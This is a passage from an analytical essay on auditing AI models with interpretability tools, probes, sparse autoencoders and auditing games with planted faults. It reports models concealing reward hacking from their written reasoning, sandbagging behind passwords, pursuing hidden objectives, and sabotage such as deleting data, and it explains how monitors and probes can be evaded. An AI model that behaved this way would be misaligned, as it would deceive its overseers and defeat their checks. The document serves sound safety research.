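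The ranks might change because she damaged the model. To test this, she should also remove randomly chosen directions, scaled to alter the activations by the same amount. She should also check that the assistant still puts a patient with chest pain ahead of one with a mild rash. If random removals change just as many ranks, the result is not evidence about the effect of payment.

The ranks might also stay the same even though the assistant does use payment. The model may encode the insurer in several directions, or a later layer may infer it again from the employer's name. After removing the direction, the auditor should train a new probe at that layer and at later ones. If the new probe can still predict the insurer, the information is still there, and unchanged ranks do not show that the assistant ignores payment.

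A probe that works on the auditor's records can also fail on the hospital's. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers describe probes that detect attempts to misuse the model. One new design handled longer inputs, but the probes generalised broadly only when the team combined the right design with training data from diverse sources. Google used these findings in probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. This is probably the best evidence that probes are useful outside the laboratory. But the makers of a misuse probe can collect examples of the requests it should detect, and they can keep correcting it after release. An auditor looking for deception has few confirmed examples from the model she is auditing and may get only one attempt.

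### When almost every alarm is false

Probes can also serve as detectors that check every reply, and Bayes' rule applies to replies as it does to models. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million replies, 100 are deceptive, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest replies, so about 1% of its 10,094 alarms are correct.

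If an auditor checked ten alarms and found that all ten replies were honest, that would not show that the detector was broken or that the model never deceives anyone. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

Counting alarms does not help much either. If the model never deceived anyone, the auditor would expect about 10,000 alarms from a million replies, typically varying by about 100 in either direction by chance. The deceptive replies add only 94. The auditor never knows the false alarm rate exactly, and even if she did, she could not use the total to distinguish the two cases.

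A second check makes the alarms more useful. If another detector had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, about 90 deceptive replies and 100 honest ones would trigger both detectors, and a person could easily read all 190. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a similar benefit from pairing probes, which take little compute, with language models prompted to classify the text. The gain is smaller if both detectors make the same mistakes.

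Real detectors of deception do worse than the one in this example. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, tests linear probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen positive example would score higher than a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it detected 18.9%. A combined detector for all three kinds of deception caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

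These figures also use different units. The false alarm rate is per turn, while the detection rate is per run, and a run can have many turns. If each turn of an honest run has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the turns are independent, a run of 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor should therefore always ask which unit a false alarm rate uses.

Another limit is that the agent in these runs was Gemini, but the probes read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of Gemini's actions. The probes detected signs of falsification in a transcript, much as a good reader might. This could be very useful to an auditor without white-box access, but it is not evidence of what Gemini computed at the time.

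### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the model's features without being told what to look for, so it matters a great deal whether those features are really the model's own. In the notation used earlier, with *ĥ* as the rebuilt activation, standard training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The number λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Neither approach trains features to have a clear meaning or to affect the model's answers. Researchers hope that accurate and sparse reconstruction will lead to both.

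In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested automated interpretability metrics on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the original and randomised models. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had another language model write an explanation of each from examples. That model then used the explanation to judge whether the right words had been marked in new passages.

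In the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's usual input with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell close to chance. The scoring method could therefore be used to distinguish structure from noise, but not to determine whether the structure came from training. The random networks may have scored well partly because language itself is sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and a random network largely preserves that sparsity.

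But the features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient. They also cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where sparse autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, so the features of trained models may still be meaningful. Heap and colleagues' result does show that an auditor cannot use a high average score for her labels as evidence that she has found out how the model works.

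*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), examines cases in which the true features are known. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and tested how well four leading autoencoder designs could recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones.

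This is a serious problem for a safety audit. Features for ordinary topics are often active, while a feature involved in a rare kind of deception might be active in one conversation in 100,000. If real models resemble the artificial data, an autoencoder is most likely to miss rare features like this one.

The group also ran an experiment on real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma-2-2B. They trained ordinary autoencoders and compared them with versions in which they kept part of the network at or near random values. The restricted versions did about as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on picking out known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted editing of the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

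That comparison is less damning than it looks, because even the restricted autoencoders had room to learn. In the mildest version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still let it turn by up to 37 degrees. But the researchers' main conclusion stands, because a fully trained autoencoder should clearly beat a restricted one if it has found the model's real features.

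*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on the raw activations, across more than a hundred classification tasks ranging from recognising historical figures to sorting headlines. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual tasks but had no consistent advantage. An auditor who already knows what she is looking for therefore has little reason to add an autoencoder.

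The other main comparison concerned steering, which means strengthening a direction to push the model's answers a certain way. In 2025, *AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, found that simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied that year that autoencoders steer well if researchers select the right features, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform the simple baselines. These replies matter less to an auditor than to someone who wants to control a model, because steering shows that a direction can change an answer, not that the model relies on it when nobody interferes. Even if strengthening a "poverty" feature tenfold lowers a patient's rank, the feature may play no part in normal use.

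Sparse autoencoders are currently a reasonable way to come up with hypotheses. An auditor might notice a feature for unpaid bills that nobody had thought to look for, then test it by removing it. If she finds no dangerous features, she should not report this as if the autoencoder had listed everything in the model.

### Several explanations for one network

Features describe activations one at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, explains that circuits are of interest because many behaviours come from several components working together across layers. A circuit could show the hospital both that the assistant represents payment and how that representation affects the ranking.

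One network may have several circuits that explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They tried isolating a circuit and then interpreting it, and also starting from an algorithm and looking for a part of the network that matched it. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had more than one interpretation. Several algorithms matched the network equally well when the researchers intervened on it, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

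Suppose a network must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the same answers in all four cases, so an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell which method the network uses. In these experiments, looking inside the network often did not settle the question either.

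In the hospital example, one circuit might run from the employer's name through low income to a lower urgency score, while another might run from the employer's name through the type of work and the risk of injury. Both might fit the ranks in the auditor's records, but the first is discrimination by wealth and the second could be medically sensible. An auditor who stopped after finding one circuit could, in good faith, fail a sound assistant or pass a faulty one.

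It is unclear how far this applies to large models. They have far more components, which allows more explanations, but they also perform many tasks with the same weights, which might rule some out. An audit does not always need a unique explanation. If every circuit that fits the data involves payment, the auditor can report that payment matters without deciding which circuit is correct. If the circuits disagree about payment, she should test them on new cases where they predict different ranks, such as a well-paid worker in a dangerous job.

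The circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which one widely used method returned very different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrased the prompts. In other work, an explanation looked faithful on the examples that produced it but failed on new ones. An auditor could therefore get a reassuring circuit from one set of prompts and never learn that another set would have given a worrying one.

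*Certified Circuits* proposes guarantees of stability as a remedy, which would help a second auditor get the same result from slightly different examples. But a stable circuit can still be one of several that fit, or the wrong one. For now, a circuit is best treated as a detailed hypothesis about the model, and its value in an audit depends on how many of its predictions the auditor has checked on examples she did not use to find it.

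### Why a fault is easier to establish than its absence

Suppose the auditor finds a direction inside the assistant that represents payment, and removing it raises the ranks of poorer patients. She can then construct two records that differ only in signs of income, run them through the unaltered assistant and show the hospital that the ranks differ. Nobody has to trust the interpretability work to accept this result, because she used it only to choose what to test.

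A clean result offers no such shortcut. It amounts to a claim about every layer, direction and input, including those she did not examine.

A flag is stronger evidence of a fault than a clean result is of its absence. Suppose a faulty assistant represents its fault in a form the auditor's tools can read 70% of the time, her search covers the right layers and inputs in 80% of those cases, and she recognises the signal in 90% of the cases that remain. She then detects only about 50% of faults (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), even though each step usually succeeds. With a false alarm rate of 5% and the earlier assumption that 10% of assistants are faulty, a flag raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 53%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 5.5%. The auditor can raise the 53% much further by demonstrating the fault in ordinary use, but she can lower the 5.5% only by searching better.

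The auditor loses this advantage if she reports a suspicious signal, such as an active "deception" feature, without following it up. Until she shows that the signal affects the model's behaviour, it is only a reason to investigate, and the developer would be right to object to a headline saying that its model lies.

For a clean result to count, the auditor needs to know that her method finds this kind of fault when it exists. The most direct way to check is to test the method on models in which someone has deliberately planted the fault. She should use the same layers, prompts and thresholds as in the audit, and a model as similar as possible to the one she is auditing. A method that finds a payment bias in one model may not find it in a model a hundred times larger.

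She also needs to say what she did not search, including the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct and any inputs she could not produce, such as conversations lasting several days. A clean result with a measured detection rate of 50% and a clear list of gaps is modest evidence that an insurer can still use.

### When training changes what the auditor reads

So far, the signal has been a passive trace of what the model does. But the vendor trains the model, and training can change the trace without changing the behaviour.

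The clearest published example involves written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Auditors and automatic monitors check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. A model can reduce this penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

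Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% over the course of training. But features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

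If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. An auditor who only counted suspicious words would have reported that the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was growing.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. However, Google had a similar run for comparison, in which the process that set the rewards no longer had access to the reasoning. The amount of hacking-related talk stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

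A developer can also produce this effect without penalising the reasoning or intending to hide anything. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce earlier experiments on open models. The researchers added a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

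*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Mikulik and colleagues, 2025) warned that this source of evidence might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. More recent tests suggest that the warning was justified. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent from its actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening in the frontier models the institute has tested before release, some faster than it expected.

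The test an auditor needs may also not exist yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any current model, but the benchmark that measures this did not exist when Google released the model. An auditor who relied on the model's written reasoning at release could not have known how much weight to give it.

Training can also alter the internal signals that interpretability tools measure, whether or not the developer intends it, so an auditor with access to activations can still face this problem.

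The auditor should ask for the training record before choosing her methods. If the developer used a probe, a monitor or the written reasoning to decide which behaviour to reward, a clean reading from the same source is weak evidence, because it may show only that the model was trained to produce that reading. She should then rely on something that played no part in training, including plain checks of what the model did. The Google researchers could detect shortcuts that the model left out of its reasoning because they also looked at its solutions. The developer may have had good reasons for training on the signal, and disclosing that it did so should count in its favour.

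### What Anthropic and Google have published

Developers already use evidence of this kind in their own safety reports. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in its 2025 system card (the document describing a model's tests and safeguards at release) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, a few months later, the company's researchers found internal representations related to evaluation awareness. When they suppressed these and reran the tests, misbehaviour increased in some cases.

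This is a good use of interpretability by the standards above. The researchers had a specific hypothesis and a causal test, and the result could have embarrassed the company. But a Claude customer could not repeat the experiment, because Anthropic does not release the weights.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) sets out a broader argument about the risk of sabotage by a model. It claims, among other things, that the model lacks consistent dangerous goals, based partly on an alignment audit and trials on models with deliberately planted faults. The report separately considers whether deception by the model could distort the evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it lacked high confidence in how well it had brought out some of the model's capabilities. Those are the right issues to examine when an audit finds no problem. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion,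 but it did not rerun the internal experiments, so its review still depends on Anthropic's measurements.

Google's use of internal signals is most visible in Gemini, where the misuse probes run as a safeguard. The company has a practical incentive to make the probes accurate, since false alarms annoy customers and missed attacks cause harm. An outside auditor could test the safeguards as a whole by sending requests to Gemini, but would need white-box access to tell whether the probe or another filter had blocked them.

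The Gemini 4 Argon report has separate subsections on independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation, but not for capabilities that could lead to a loss of control. Outsiders may have contributed to that assessment too, since the report also has a general part on external testing. The three risks with their own subsections involve misuse, the area where outsiders can learn most by sending prompts and reading the answers. Internal evidence would add the most to the assessment of loss of control, and an auditor would need the deepest access to check it.

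Published outside work on both companies' models thus consists mostly of behavioural tests and reviews of the developer's reasoning. For now, a relying party should treat a developer's claim to have "looked inside the model" as first-party evidence. The work may be careful and honest, as the Sonnet 4.5 experiment appears to have been. But the company chose which experiments to run and which to publish, so selective reporting can distort its evidence as much as a hired auditor's.

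### A minimum standard of evidence

An interpretability finding should meet five requirements before a relying party gives it any weight. For the hospital's assistant, they would look like this.

1. **Prior hypothesis.** Before opening the model, the auditor records what would fail the assistant, such as more than one changed rank in 1,000, and the layers, data and thresholds she will use. She may explore freely afterwards, but has to label whatever she finds as exploratory until she has tested it on fresh data.
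2. **Positive and negative controls.** The method must find a payment bias in an assistant that has one, and report nothing in an assistant that does not. She also runs it with shuffled labels, with random directions and on a network with random weights. If the random network gives similar results, she has learned about her tools or about language, not about the assistant.
3. **Causal test.** She removes the payment signal and measures the ranks, checks that the assistant otherwise works normally, and confirms that the information is really gone. Strengthening the signal is useful as a supplement but cannot replace removal.
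4. **Held-out prediction.** She uses her explanation to predict the ranks of records that neither she nor the vendor has used before, including some from the hospital itself. She writes the predictions down first. At least some of them should be surprising, in the sense that a competing explanation would predict something else.
5. **Stated error rates.** She reports how often the method caught faulty assistants and how often it flagged sound ones, with the number of each. If it caught 45 out of 50, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If it flagged none of 20 sound assistants, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

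Few published interpretability results would meet all of these requirements, and a developer might fairly object that a strict rule would delay useful warnings. The standard should therefore be looser for warnings than for reassurance. An auditor who finds a signal that changes behaviour should tell the developer at once, even if she has tested only a few control models. She has much less excuse for publishing a clean result early, since hospitals may buy the assistant because of it.

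The fifth requirement is the hardest for an auditor to meet alone. She can write down a hypothesis and run a causal test on the vendor's model, but she cannot calculate a detection rate from a single model whose faults nobody knows.

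## Testing auditors on models with known faults

Another organisation can measure an auditor's detection rate and false alarm rate by training a payment bias into some copies of an assistant, leaving other copies sound, and counting how many of each she flags. These two rates are the best definition of her competence, but they hold only for the conditions of the test, including the kind of fault, the size of the model, her access to it and the hours she had.

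Credentials are a poor substitute for testing auditors on models with known faults. For years, courts accepted forensic examiners as experts because of their training and experience. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, write that people in such fields now widely accept that credentials alone do not predict performance well enough. Accreditation goes further, but even accredited laboratories can miss a serious flaw for years, as happened in one computer security case.

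### A flaw that survived about 80 evaluations

Infineon makes secure elements, small chips that guard secret keys in products such as passports, computers and login devices. To sign a message, the chip combines its secret key *d* with a random number *k* that it uses only once:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *r* is a number derived from *k*, *N* is a fixed public number, and "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. Everyone can see *r* and *s*, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can work out *d*.

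Infineon's software calculated *k*⁻¹ through a series of divisions that took more or less time depending on the numbers involved. The software first disguised *k* by multiplying it by another random number, but that number was only 32 bits long, too short to protect *k*. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, recorded the electromagnetic signals of a YubiKey, a device for logging in to online accounts, and recovered its secret key. The attack requires a few minutes with the opened device and about €10,000 of equipment, although Roche also used an oscilloscope that added roughly €30,000.

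The flaw had been in Infineon's library for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. The laboratories were accredited and had access to the source code, which Roche lacked.

If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been 1.7%. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower than 5% or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is plausible, because the chips shared a library and a laboratory has little reason to re-examine code that others have already cleared.

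Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had certified many of the chips, took steps to deal with the affected products, but none of these would show whether the laboratories could now catch a similar flaw. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with corrected software and continued to analyse other products. BSI had announced that German identity cards were not vulnerable. It left manufacturers to tell their own customers about updates, and said it had shared information through the European certifiers' disclosure process. In a later talk, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), Roche listed further new certificates and noted that Infineon had made no public statement.

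The laboratories can reasonably argue in their defence that attacks improve with time. Roche knew of no earlier attack on this version of the algorithm, and a 2020 paper had called it safe as far as its authors knew. A laboratory that passed the library in 2012 may have done everything anyone could expect. This defence is weaker for the later evaluations, since researchers had been publishing attacks on a close relative of the algorithm since at least 2017. Roche was also surprised that such a sensitive operation took a variable amount of time. But variable timing does not always lead to an attack, and Roche took two years, with long pauses, to develop this one.

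EUCLEAK therefore shows that accreditation does not guarantee detection, but not how often these laboratories miss flaws, since they may have caught hundreds of others. Calculating that rate requires testing the laboratories on products whose flaws are already known.

### Proficiency testing in other fields

Laboratories that test water, blood or drugs already do this. A provider prepares a batch of identical samples, checks that they really are identical and stable, and establishes the correct answer. It sends one to each laboratory and compares the results. For a measured quantity, the usual score is

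*z* = (laboratory's result − correct value) / accepted spread

A laboratory that reports 11.2 micrograms of lead per litre when the water contains 10 and the accepted spread is 0.5 gets a score of 2.4. By convention, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning and one beyond 3 is a failure.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), also known as ISO/IEC 17043, sets rules for providers of such tests on impartiality, statistical design, correct values, complaints and appeals. Its definition of laboratories includes all kinds of bodies that assess products or organisations, so the standard could cover model auditors too. ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), a notice from the international association of accreditation bodies, gave providers until 31 May 2026 to move to this edition.

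Forensic laboratories have to take proficiency tests regularly to keep their accreditation, which gives them a reason to prefer easy tests. Scurich and Albright report that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a major American provider, acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. Firearms examiners usually got 1% or less of the company's questions wrong, and some told courts that they had never made an error.

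In 2023, the company sent out a harder test. Examiners had to decide whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a sample. None of the bullets did. One came from a visibly different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. For the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches, 48% were "inconclusive" and about a third were correct. The professional association blamed the examiners' decisions, while Scurich and Albright also blame the design of the tests. An error rate is not very informative unless the test includes difficult cases.

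The provider should count "inconclusive" answers as missed faults when it calculates an auditor's detection rate. Suppose an auditor examines 20 faulty models, flags ten, passes one and calls nine inconclusive. Her detection rate is 50% if the provider counts the inconclusive answers as misses, but 91% if it leaves them out. The provider should also report the inconclusive answers separately, since a hospital would treat them differently from a pass.

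In most proficiency tests, laboratories do not know the answer but do know they are being tested, which can distort the result. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* relays anecdotes about laboratories that stop other work to concentrate on test samples, and describes some that measure a test sample several times and report the average, when they would measure an ordinary sample once. *Blind testing in firearms* makes a similar point about examiners who recognise a test by its packaging and paperwork. An auditor's ordinary work, as opposed to what she is capable of, can therefore be measured only with a blind test.

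### Games with hidden faults

AI researchers have begun to run similar tests, called auditing games. One team plants a fault in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training), whatever the user wanted. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about some fifty flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

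Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. They used conversations, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the one team without them failed. The lack of access plausibly explains the failure, but with only four teams, a difference in skill could also explain it. The game included no models without faults, so it could not measure false alarms.

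The later replication suggests that a result can depend heavily on the test model. In the original game, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of attempts, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost never worked on the copy, which researchers built from an open model and trained somewhat differently. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that was active when the model exploited the flaws, but it also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have helped a team that did not know the answer.

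*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both sound models and models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during a test. One team at Britain's AI Security Institute trained two models to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three sound models, some with odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify which of the five were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts and probes.

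The auditing team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three sound models. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, because training on a single correct example restored that model's full performance. But this training sometimes improved sound models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. The second phase would have looked like a success if the game had contained only sandbaggers, because there would have been no sound models to flag by mistake.

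Anthropic's auditors did much better in a test of the company's own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and included two sound versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who normally takes part in such audits then had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

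The saboteurs were fairly easy to find because nobody had trained them to hide. Even so, only one of the three could be identified from the automated agent's reports and scores. The agent had usually marked individual conversations correctly, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised the results from thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

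### AuditBench and later benchmarks

A few games cannot show which tools work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They trained four models to show each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests.

The four versions combine two ways of planting a fault with two ways of hiding it. Some models learned the faulty behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. To train the models not to reveal the behaviour, the researchers either trained them only on good evasive answers or also penalised answers that revealed it.

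The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the fault, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 set-ups and ran each 16 times per model.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. One made the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and another supplied the first words of the target's reply. Without the second model to write the prompts, these methods gave no improvement, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

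White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and taught by example to hide their faults. Where the researchers had also penalised confessions, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall but helped in one case. The agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with an autoencoder, and in 14 or 15 with several other tools, including the black-box ones with a prompt writer.

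How the researchers planted and hid the faults mattered about as much as the tools. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and penalized for confessing. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group. The same auditor could therefore look twice as good on a test built from one kind of training as on a test built from another.

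These results do not settle whether white-box access is useful. In the British game, the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model so well that their answers revealed little. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* calls white-box methods significantly more promising than black-box ones for that problem, though fragile. Many of the faults in AuditBench's models, by contrast, show up in ordinary conversation. AuditBench's agent also used its tools poorly. For instance, when an autoencoder pointed to programming problems, the agent asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was cheating on tests. A human specialist or a stronger agent might do better with the same evidence.

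*How to train your model organism* (2026) comes closest to the hospital example. The researchers planted race and gender biases in clinical models and had an AI agent look for them. With black-box tools, the agent did best on models that openly used the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A test of hospital auditors should therefore include biased assistants that never mention the patient's insurance.

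*Pando* (2026) removes this shortcut. Each model follows a planted set of decision rules, and the auditing agent sees ten inputs and outputs, with or without readings from an interpretability tool. It must then predict the model's decisions on new inputs, which is close to the held-out prediction in the minimum standard above. The tools performed poorly, and the researchers argue that methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed on real models.

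A provider also has to check that its faulty models actually show the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. A provider that used the other six might mark down an auditor for missing a behaviour that was barely present.

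### How many models a test needs

If an auditor's true detection rate is *D*, her chance of finding all *n* independent faults planted in a test is *D*ⁿ. With a rate of 80%, she would find 14 out of 14 only 4.4% of the time, so a perfect score on 14 faults shows with 95% confidence that her rate is above 80%. Thirteen faults are too few, because she would find them all 5.5% of the time. To show a rate above 90% with the same confidence, she must find 29 out of 29.

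| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Faults needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

Even a good auditor, who catches 95% of faults, has only a 49% chance of finding all 14 in the small test. If the provider uses 30 faults and allows two misses, that auditor's chance of passing rises to 81%, while an auditor who catches 80% or less still has at most a 4.4% chance. The provider must choose the number of faults and allowed misses before the test, since it could otherwise keep adding models until an auditor passed.

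It must also publish every attempt, because otherwise an auditor could retake the test and report only a pass, just as a vendor could commission three audits and publish only the best. An auditor that finds each fault 80% of the time has a 36% chance of passing at least one of ten different 14-fault tests.

An auditor who flags every model would also find 14 out of 14 faulty ones, so the test must include sound models, mixed in at random. If she raises no false alarms on 14 sound models, her false alarm rate is below about 20%, and if she raises none on 59, it is below 5%. Suppose she makes no mistakes on 14 faulty and 14 sound models, and a hospital cautiously assumes that she detects 80% of faulty models and flags 20% of sound ones. If 10% of assistants are faulty, an assistant she passes has a 2.7% chance of being faulty, and one she flags has only a 31% chance. A test with 14 sound models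 is therefore enough to make her passes useful, but she would have to confirm her flags by other means.

The results published to date fall far short of these numbers. Anthropic's three detections out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and its zero false alarms out of two are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models, with only one auditing team, to estimate such rates.

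The formula also assumes that the faults are independent. Fourteen assistants with the same payment bias, trained in the same way, would be closer to one fault than to 14. AuditBench's 16 runs per model show how much an agent's results vary by chance, but each set-up is tested on only 14 behaviours. A provider should vary the fault, the training and the original model, and report a separate rate for each kind of fault. If hospitals want a rate above 80% for both payment bias and deception, she needs 14 varied examples of each.

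This takes a lot of work. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the team spent an average of 32 person-hours on each model. At that pace, 28 models would take one person more than five months of full-time work.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their AuditBench models received narrow extra training, which changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help with natural ones.

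But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. A model that sandbags naturally might have to reason about when to fail, which would leave traces in its written reasoning, whereas Taylor and colleagues trained theirs to fail without any such reasoning. So a test score is not a reliable upper or lower limit on an auditor's skill with real models, but it is still useful for ruling out auditors. A hospital has no good reason to trust an auditor to find a natural payment bias if she misses most planted ones. A provider could make the test more realistic by adding natural faults that a developer found and confirmed in its own older models.

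Leaks are a simpler problem. AuditBench's models and training data are public, which helps researchers develop new tools, such as the one in *WaXup* (2026), which trains models to describe their own hidden behaviours. In an examination, though, auditors could look up the answers beforehand. The provider therefore needs a private stock of models, has to retire each one once auditors learn the answer, and should forbid auditors to share what they saw.

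Auditors will still tune their methods to the test. Anthropic's researchers had this problem with the AI agents they built to replay the hidden-objective game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13% of the time and that many agents pooling their findings won 42%. But the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, and they warn that the results may not be representative. Some tuning is welcome, since an auditor who practises on payment biases may get better at finding them. To check whether the auditor has learned anything more general, the provider should include kinds of fault that have never appeared in its earlier tests.

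Most of these experiments used open models much smaller than frontier models. Anthropic's sabotage test shows that a developer can plant faults in a model close to its current products, but an outside provider would need the developer's help to do this. Until developers agree to help, a certificate should state the largest model on which the auditor has shown she can find faults.

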